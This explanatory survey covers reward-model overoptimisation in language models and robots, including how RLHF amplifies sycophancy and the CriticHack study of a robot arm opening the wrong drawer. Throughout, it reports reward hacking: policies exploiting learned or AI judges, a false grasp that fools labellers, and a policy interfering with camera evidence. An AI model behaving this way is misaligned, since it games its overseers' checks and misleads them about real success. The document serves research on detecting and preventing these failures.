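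The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. When random noise changed a third of the labels, mostly on close pairs, the curve still explained about 95%. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain, but the benefit of extra labels clearly shrinks quickly.

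The formula also suggests that the KL divergence worth allowing during optimisation grows with ln M, so 500 times as many comparisons justify only about twice as much divergence (ln 600 is 6.4 and ln 300,000 is 12.6). The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Their labels came from the gold model, so the rule has not been tested on people's labels.

### Noise alone does not make the result fall

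If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero, then the expected true score of an answer is

proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is real. The policy improves by less than the rise in the proxy score, but more optimisation never makes it worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the falling gold scores in their experiments must come from noise with a different distribution or from something other than noise. They attribute most of the fall to behaviour unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data.

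Random errors in preference labels were also the milder kind of error. But the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so these experiments only measure what the small models learned wrongly from correct labels. Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out another source of overoptimisation, which is the difference between labels and what people really want. Their example is the simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

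### What the optimal policy looks like under a KL penalty

The fitted curves describe averages, but they don't show which behaviours become more common. With the KL penalty introduced earlier, there is an exact answer. Training maximises

E[r(y)] − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(y) is the proxy reward of a response or rollout y and τ is the weight of the penalty. Define a new policy by reweighting the starting policy π₀:

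π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = τ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

τ ln Z − τ × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so the reweighted policy is the unique optimum.

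To see the effect in the earlier example of the false grasp, suppose the starting policy misses the object in 60% of attempts, grasps it in 30% and only appears to grasp it in 10%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0, 3 and 4 respectively. The false grasp scores highest because it fooled the judges who labelled the model's training data.

| τ | KL divergence | Misses | Real grasps | False grasps |
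|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| 1.4 | 0.55 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.1% | 29% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 2.04 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Real grasps become more common and then nearly disappear, just as the gold score rose and then fell. At first, real and false grasps both increase because both replace misses. Someone who checked the robot at τ = 1.4 would find that its success rate had risen from 30% to 52%, and might not worry about the false grasps.

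With weak optimisation, a simpler rule is enough. When τ is large, exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the probability p of an outcome changes by about

p × (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward overall) / τ.

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the policy's average. In the example the average is 1.3, so the rule predicts that false grasps will gain 0.1 × 2.7/10, or 2.7 percentage points, at τ = 10. The exact gain is 2.9 points. The same rule holds at each later stage with the current policy's average. Real grasps score 3, so they start to decline once the average passes 3, just below τ = 1.4. *CriticHack* tests the rule on robots.

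### How training enlarges a bias in human labels

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this reasoning to language models that agree with users' false beliefs. They ask when a bias in people's labels leads to more agreement after training. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter for this question. They average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), over these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If it is positive, weak optimisation increases agreement.

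Suppose people choose the answer that agrees with them in 60% of comparisons, whichever two answers they see. Agreement then earns ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 more reward. Training amplifies this mild preference more as τ falls. A policy that initially agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time would agree 39% of the time after training with τ = 1, 76% with τ = 0.2 and 96% with τ = 0.1.

The average log-odds can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of their comparisons. If nine tenths of the agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the rest win only 1%, agreeing answers win 54% overall. But the average of the log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

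To measure how often the bias occurs in practice, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the rule predicts.

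The experiment did not measure the original labels directly. Different instructions produced the agreeing and correcting responses, so some of the difference in scores may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. The experiment is good evidence that optimisation follows the bias in the reward, but weaker evidence that people's wish for agreement caused that bias.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the rule. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while a correcting answer scores 5 in one case out of ten and otherwise 0. Agreement has the higher mean score, 1 against 0.5, so it becomes more common at first. Once τ falls below about 6.2, the rare answers that score 5 raise the average for correcting answers above 1, and agreement starts to decline. Below about 3.3, agreement is less common than before training. The reversal is desirable in this example, but a rare exploit with a very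 high score would come to dominate a policy in the same way. A short test run with weak optimisation may not show which behaviour will dominate under stronger optimisation.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a reward model with a low average error can still produce a very poor policy. The policy is safe if the error is low enough, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of training data for which the policy can fail badly. Regularisation methods such as the KL penalty don't remove the problem.

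For example, suppose a useless behaviour occurs in one attempt out of 1,000, and the reward model scores it 5 points too high. If everything else correctly scores 0, the average error is only 0.005. With τ = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the useless behaviour by e¹⁰ (about 22,000), so the behaviour occurs 96% of the time. The average error weights each behaviour by how often it occurred before training, but training changes those frequencies.

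In practice, training may never find such a behaviour. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that errors about improbable outputs have little effect on ordinary reinforcement learning, provided that training doesn't last too long. A robot that practises for 86 attempts, about as many as in RoboReward's real-robot runs, has only an 8% chance of showing a behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. In a simulator that runs for a million steps, the behaviour would almost certainly appear.

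Shang and colleagues also show that some scoring errors help training. A policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs if they are more probable than the best one, because training reinforces what the policy already does often. Scoring the mediocre outputs too low can then speed up learning. Similarly, partial credit can do harm when the starting policy produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. For robots, the evidence so far favours partial credit, since scores for partial progress worked better than scores for success alone in RoboReward's simulated tasks. When an arm rarely succeeds, the benefit of the extra guidance may outweigh the risk of getting stuck on half-finished attempts.

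*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every output correctly but with which the true reward improves arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the scores are so close together that they provide almost no training signal. Best-of-n selection is unaffected because it uses only the ranking.

These results suggest that researchers should judge a reward model partly by the policies it produces. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to give more weight to harmful errors. The adjusted measure usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A learned reward that worked for one policy can also fail when reused to train a new one from scratch, as McKinney, Duan and colleagues describe in *On The Fragility of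 Learned Reward Functions*. Their experiments included continuous control, which is closer to robotics than text is.

### KL penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

A KL penalty mainly has the same effect as stopping training earlier. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty gave no better result than stopping training at the same distance. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. In the grasping example, a penalty of τ = 1.4 gives the best result, while τ = 0.5 gives a worse result than no training. Finding the right value requires someone who can tell real grasps from false ones.

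Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fits policies trained directly on preference labels, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so the policy evidently had other biases to exploit.

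An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses their average or lowest score. This helps less when the models make the same errors. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and each model's error also has a variance of 1, of which 0.25 is common to all the models. By the formula for noise, 50% of the proxy's gain is real with one model and 70% with an average of four. However many models are averaged, the real share can't exceed 80%. In experiments with text, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) similarly concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

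Fresh labels could help more. Suppose researchers divide the training into k rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round covers d/k and the total gold score is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The gain over a single round is βd ln k. In the worked example for reinforcement learning, four rounds would raise the peak from 0.9 to 3.6 and move it to four times the distance. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula and expect it to break down when the rounds become too short. The formula also leaves α unchanged, so fresh labels don't recover what is lost to noise. They also don't help when the judges are wrong, as with the false grasp.

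### Asking a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with a slower but more accurate language model. The reward model compares two answers and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. If the pair is too far, the language model compares the answers instead.

Their measure of uncertainty excludes pairs that are hard to judge only because the two options are close, since a stronger judge wouldn't help much where people disagree.

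On a set of hard comparisons in which style distracts from content, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. For the same number of calls to the language model, sending it the pairs the reward model was uncertain about gave more accurate preferences than sending it random pairs, and led to better policies.

However, 46.6% is slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that an attractive style sometimes misleads the reward model in a consistent way. If the style is familiar from the model's training data, such pairs can escape review, as consistent errors do in ROVED. The judge can also have blind spots, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy trained on AI judgements can learn to exploit them.

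### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Researchers can also admit that they don't know the true reward and train for the worst one that is still plausible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ on the behaviour of the starting policy. If both are measured in standard deviations, the improvement in true reward is at least

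ρ × G − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²),

where G is the gain in proxy reward and χ² measures how much the trained policy has changed how often each situation and action occurs. Their algorithm maximises this guaranteed improvement.

In the grasping example, the reward can lead to 95% false grasps despite a correlation of 0.69, which might look reassuring. At τ = 1.4, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.48 standard deviations. At τ = 0.5, it gives −0.03, which does not guarantee any improvement, and real grasps have fallen from 30% to 29%.

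In five simulated environments modelled on real-world problems, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier algorithm, ORPO, which penalises the same kind of change but relies on a single proxy. However, the method needs a value for ρ, which researchers can't calculate without some measurements of the true reward. It also offers no protection in situations that the starting policy never reaches, because the correlation isn't measured there. A robot that starts with random movements will reach almost none of the situations that matter for its task.

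When researchers know which behaviour the reward wrongly favours, they can subtract a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement with false beliefs from increasing. In the example with a 60% preference for agreement, this penalty is 0.41, the same size as the bias. They didn't test the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable detector of the bad behaviour. For the robot, a detector that could tell false grasps from real ones would already solve most of the problem.

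### What may not carry over to robots

Researchers usually treat a language model's answer as a single choice, but a robot makes hundreds of choices in a row. The KL divergences of these steps add up. For 300,000 comparisons, ln M gives a total of 12.6, which over a rollout of 240 steps averages only about 0.05 per step. Harmless differences in how the arm moves could account for much of that total. A tiny change at one important moment, such as reaching for a cup instead of a bowl, can ruin the attempt while adding very little to the KL divergence.

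The reweighting formula is also less exact for robots. It holds for whole rollouts only if the same movements always have the same result. When an object sometimes slips, the policy can make a movement more probable, but it can't change how often the object slips after that movement. Best-of-n selection has a more basic problem, because a physical robot can't make 1,000 attempts and keep only the best one.

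Camera views add a kind of error that could not occur in the text experiments, where the gold model and the small reward models were given the same complete answer. A camera shows only part of a scene, and the robot can change what the camera shows by moving. Wang and colleagues group such manipulation with tampering with tests and logs, because the policy interferes with the evidence instead of exploiting a judge's preferences. The gains from larger reward models and more labels in the text experiments may therefore not carry over to camera views.

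Physical limits may reduce overoptimisation in robots. A language model can write almost any text, but an arm has limited reach and speed, so it cannot perform some behaviours that a reward model would score far too highly. Practice on a real robot is also slow, and a run of a hundred attempts may end before true performance peaks. Neither limit helps when the exploit is easy, as it was for the arm that RoboReward rewarded for grabbing the nearest object.

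## A robot trained on AI rewards that opened the wrong drawer

In the text experiments, a large gold model showed whether optimisation had really improved the answers. A simulator can do this for robots because it records where every drawer and cube ends up. *CriticHack*, published in October 2026, used these records to see what a robot arm learned from a frozen AI reward model. The arm got better at opening the drawer it was told to open, but also opened the wrong drawer more often. The reward model separated successes from failures, and the success rate rose during training, so it passed both of the checks researchers usually make.

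### One instruction and a tempting second drawer

The arm's instruction was "open the middle drawer", and an attempt succeeded if that drawer ended at least 54 mm open. The drawer above it started partly open. If the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and didn't complete the task, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. In most of the other failures, the arm made little progress with any drawer.

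The arm used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a short sequence of movements over several steps. After learning only from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer, the VLM trained on about a million robot recordings, received eight frames and the instruction. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame.

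The researchers trained a control group with the same policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but on the true reward, which was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from the reward or from chance. The researchers tested every trained policy on the same 512 simulated starts.

### Both outcomes rose together

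The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its own stopping rule | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True reward | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. The small rise in wrong-object failures under the true reward could easily be chance, but the 9.2-point gap between the two rewards is unlikely to be (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). Three more runs with each reward on a second machine gave similar results, and the gap over all eight runs per reward was 8.3 points.

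The third row uses the procedure that Liang and colleagues recommend for Robometer. The robot receives a penalty for every step, and the attempt ends once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also passed it about 60 steps earlier on average, so the robot received a smaller total penalty when it opened the wrong drawer.

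Most of the new wrong-object failures replaced attempts that had achieved nothing. The arm had learned to pull a drawer open but not to choose the right one. In a second study, which started from a policy already trained on learned rewards, the researchers compared 2,560 pairs of attempts from before and after Robometer training, matched by starting conditions. In 302 pairs, another kind of failure became a success, and in 189 it became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

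Over the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that rise came from attempts in which the arm also opened the upper drawer. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the true reward.

### The same policies on a physical arm

The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka arm in front of a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. They ran 120 trials with the starting policy, 120 with the Robometer policies and 120 with the true-reward policies. Each of the two trained groups included policies from three training runs.

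The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the true reward. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but it excludes zero. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the true-reward policies.

Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward. Neither rise is large enough to rule out chance. The physical trials confirm that wrong-object failures increased, but they are only weak evidence that success did too.

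### How an accuracy of 0.850 hid the problem

The researchers measured Robometer's accuracy as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the starting policy's attempts, the value was 0.850, which most researchers would accept.

Those attempts included 424 failures, of which 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were of other kinds. Robometer scored successes above the other failures 91.4% of the time, but above wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is:

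0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero and the overall accuracy would still be 0.76. The second study came close to this. Wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes and made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, but the overall accuracy was 0.813.

The researchers tested whether Robometer uses the word "middle" by scoring the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero, so Robometer can distinguish between kinds of task. With "open the top drawer", the average score for videos in which the middle drawer opened rose from 0.68 to 0.75, when it should have fallen, while the average for videos in which only the top drawer opened stayed at about 0.60. RoboReward 8B also gave slightly higher scores to the middle drawer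 when the instruction named the top one.

This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues, who report that an arm trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object. Their arm had to pick a bowl out of a dish rack, and a bowl looks different from a cup, while the drawers differ mainly in position. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the researchers drew these pairs from across the whole dataset, so a model can reject a towel video for a drawer instruction without learning to tell one drawer from another. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Robometer was nearly perfect on a set of simulated tasks about objects, but less accurate on sets about spatial relations and longer tasks.

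### The reweighting rule applied to the drawer

The rule for weak optimisation in the previous section estimates the change in an outcome's share of attempts as that share times the gap between the outcome's mean reward and the policy's average, divided by the KL penalty's weight τ. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32 because most were other failures, which averaged about 0.18. With τ = 1, successes should therefore gain 17.2 × 0.32 = 5.5 percentage points and wrong-object failures 14.1 × 0.29 = 4.1 points. The other failures should lose the combined 9.6 points.

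The researchers also did the full calculation by reweighting the starting policy's 512 attempts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training, then counting the outcomes.

| Outcome | Share before training | Mean score | Predicted change | Measured change, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +9.7 | +10.0 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
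| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −16.9 | −20.1 |

The prediction for success is very close, but the prediction for wrong-object failures is too low. This may be because reweighting can only change how often the arm does things it already did, while training can also produce new behaviour. The researchers made this calculation after training, so it explains the result but didn't forecast it.

The rule also shows why comparing successes with wrong-object failures can't settle the question. Suppose a better reward model gave every success 0.9 and every wrong-object failure 0.6. Successes would always score higher, but both would still score well above the average, which other failed attempts would lower, so both would become more common at first.

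If successes really did score higher, stronger optimisation would eventually reverse the growth of wrong-object failures. If every attempt scored exactly the mean for its outcome, these failures would start to decline once the policy's average reward passed 0.61. By then they would make up about 37% of attempts and successes about 59%. The success rate would have more than tripled, and a researcher who watched only that rate would have missed the rise in wrong-object failures.

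### When success falls instead

Real scores vary among attempts with the same outcome, and the highest scores matter most under strong optimisation. If most of the top scores go to wrong-object failures, those failures eventually replace successes. The success rate then falls, as the gold score did in the text experiments, so anyone who measures success will notice.

*CriticHack* also produced this second pattern. In another set of experiments, the researchers left the diffusion policy unchanged and used training only to choose among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise, each of which tends to lead to a particular movement. In one run trained on Robometer's scores, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training on the true reward gave 54 successes and one wrong-object failure. Successes fell in all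 five Robometer runs of this kind on the drawer task, though in two of them the fall could be due to chance.

The trained policies concentrated on a few sequences. Their average KL divergence from the starting policy was 2.07, about what it would be if they chose evenly among 3 of the 24 sequences. In the drawer attempts from these runs, Robometer scored a success above a wrong-object failure only about 20% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 0.60. An ordinary accuracy check would probably have raised doubts about the reward here.

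LIV, the embedding model that ROVED uses by default, produced the second pattern when the arm had to stack a red cube rather than a blue one. In four runs, successes out of 64 fell from 15–24 to 2–6.

Across 26 settings with the fixed noise sequences, predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The researchers set the strength of the reweighting from the reward gain they had measured after training, so these predictions were not forecasts either.

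### Forecasts for stacking cubes

The forecasts came from a second task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube lay nearby, either blue or a slightly different red. Half of the starting policy's demonstrations showed the bright red cube being stacked, and half showed the decoy. The policy chose mostly by position, and it usually kept reaching for the same place when the researchers swapped the two cubes.

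A wrong-object stack on this task therefore mainly replaces a correct stack, so the relevant comparison is between the scores of those two kinds of stack, not with the average over all attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions. With the near-red decoy, the cube's position affected the score more than whether it was the right cube. The researchers wrote down a prediction for each of three arrangements before training.

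| Target's position | Decoy | Mean score, target stacked | Mean score, decoy stacked | Predicted rise in wrong-object stacks | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two arrangements without a predicted rise, Robometer training also increased success to 88% and 84%. Training on the true reward eliminated wrong-object stacks in every arrangement.

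The first and third arrangements differ only in the blue decoy. Robometer gave blue stacks a very low score (0.17), which lowered the average score for taking the cube in the decoy's position. Because the policy made one choice of position for both decoys, it also stopped taking the near-red cube. More varied practice can therefore remove an exploit without changing the reward model, though here that depended on how the policy chose its cube.

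### A check before training

The researchers turned the rule into a test that anyone can run before optimising a policy.

1. **Run the starting policy.** They used between 120 and 512 attempts.
2. **Label each attempt** as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can do this automatically. With a physical robot, a person can watch the videos.
3. **Score every attempt** with the reward model.
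4. **Compare the averages.** If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace, expect training to make them more common.

Step 2 requires little human work. At half a minute per video, labelling 120 attempts would take an hour, compared with 42 hours for all 5,040 attempts in a training run. The judgement is also fairly easy, because a person only has to see which drawer moved. People label these attempts to look for systematic errors in the AI's scores before the robot can learn from them.

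The researchers tried steps 3 and 4 on videos of the starting policy's physical trials. Robometer's average score was 0.59 for the 10 wrong-object failures, 0.34 for the 13 successes and 0.10 for all 120 trials. The wrong-object failures scored higher than the successes, so the test gives a clear warning on real video, even with so few examples.

Its prediction was correct in all nine studies in which the researchers trained the whole policy, and they made it beforehand in seven of them. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and four of the five drawer studies began with the same policy.

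The choice of comparison in step 4 can also change the prediction. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the researchers compared it with the overall average. If they had done the same for stacking, they would have predicted a rise in all three arrangements and been wrong about two. Anyone using the test on a new task first has to find out which outcomes can replace each other.

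The test can also miss failures that are rare at the start. If the starting policy opens the wrong drawer in 1% of attempts, there is a 30% chance that it won't do so in any of 120 attempts. A person also has to know which failures to look for, because the labels in step 2 don't cover exploits that nobody has thought of.

### What to do after a warning

Stopping training early does not help much, because wrong-object failures rose along with success at every checkpoint. In the second drawer study, success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training, and wrong-object failures by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. A KL penalty would probably not help much either, because the Robometer and true-reward policies ended up about equally far from the starting policy.

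Two simple repairs failed. The first subtracted the score a video received under the instruction for the wrong drawer. Because Robometer barely distinguishes the drawers, the resulting scores ranked most wrong-object failures above successes. The second gave no reward if any drawer except the middle one moved by more than 1 mm. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer slightly, so this rule removed almost all of the reward for succeeding. After training with this rule, the arm succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts.

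Outcome labels worked much better. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise success, using 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, then multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's. Training with this combined score, starting from the second study's policy, raised success by 15.5 points and left wrong-object failures about the same. But the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. People could label a similar number of attempts by a physical robot, but the classifier's training data would then include their mistakes.

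### Putting the other drawers back

The last repair needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator recreates the scene at the eight moments used for scoring. In each scene, it returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the arm and the named object where they were at that moment, and renders a new picture. Robometer then scores the new pictures. If the attempt opened only the upper drawer, they show the arm beside a drawer that hasn't moved.

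Before training, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Successes still scored 0.61. The check therefore predicted no rise in wrong-object failures. Training largely confirmed this, with success rising by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as under the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

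Policies trained in simulation on the new pictures also opened the wrong drawer less often on the physical arm, in 10.8% of 120 trials compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. Their success rates were about the same (18.3% against 17.5%).

The researchers also rendered the scenes a second time without moving anything back, to check whether the re-rendering itself was responsible. Wrong-object failures rose as before. In stacking, two of these three runs ended with a single success in 128 attempts, down from 24. The stacking exploit is so damaging that anyone watching the success rate would notice it, unlike the drawer exploit.

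The method needs a simulator that can restore any moment of an attempt, so it can't be used directly when a robot trains in the real world. Someone also has to specify which objects the instruction names, which is harder for "clear the table" than for "open the middle drawer". The method also hides what happened to the other objects, including accidental damage, so an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer would get the same score as one that avoids it. A safety-critical task would need a separate penalty for damage.

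### Would other AI judges have noticed?

In *No Free Checker*, which appeared a month before *CriticHack*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods of judging robot behaviour. They called the study of how far a robot can be optimised against a learned judge "largely undeveloped", and noted that each reward model's robustness claims come from its own developers. They propose rescoring a policy's apparent successes with a panel of judges that the policy never trained on, and reporting how many the panel rejects.

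The panel would need judges with different weaknesses. RoboReward 8B gave the starting policy's successes and its wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95. If it had been the only judge on the panel for a policy trained with Robometer, it would probably have approved most of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

Newer general-purpose models may not solve this. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes a recording in which a robot drops a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna scored this as further progress, and Claude's score reached the maximum. Several specialised reward models lowered their scores when the robot let go but then raised them again. A single recording from a camera on the robot's wrist doesn't show how common the error is, and nobody trained a policy on the scores.

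### How far the result reaches

*CriticHack* tests cause and effect carefully, but only on two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward and small policies built for a single task. A general-purpose policy that already follows instructions well might rarely reach for the wrong drawer, so training would have fewer such attempts to reinforce. The partly open upper drawer may also have made the mistake unusually easy. However, the result held at every threshold the researchers used to define a wrong-object failure, from 5 to 40 mm.

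No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply as of early December 2026.

The reward models also stayed frozen, and no person judged the arm while it trained. If people had kept labeling clips during training, as in PEBBLE, they would eventually have compared the upper drawer opening with the middle drawer opening, and most would presumably have chosen correctly. A hybrid such as ROVED might not show people these clips, because its embedding model and reward model might both score any open drawer as progress. An experiment could test this by adding a few hundred human labels to the drawer task and varying which attempts people see.
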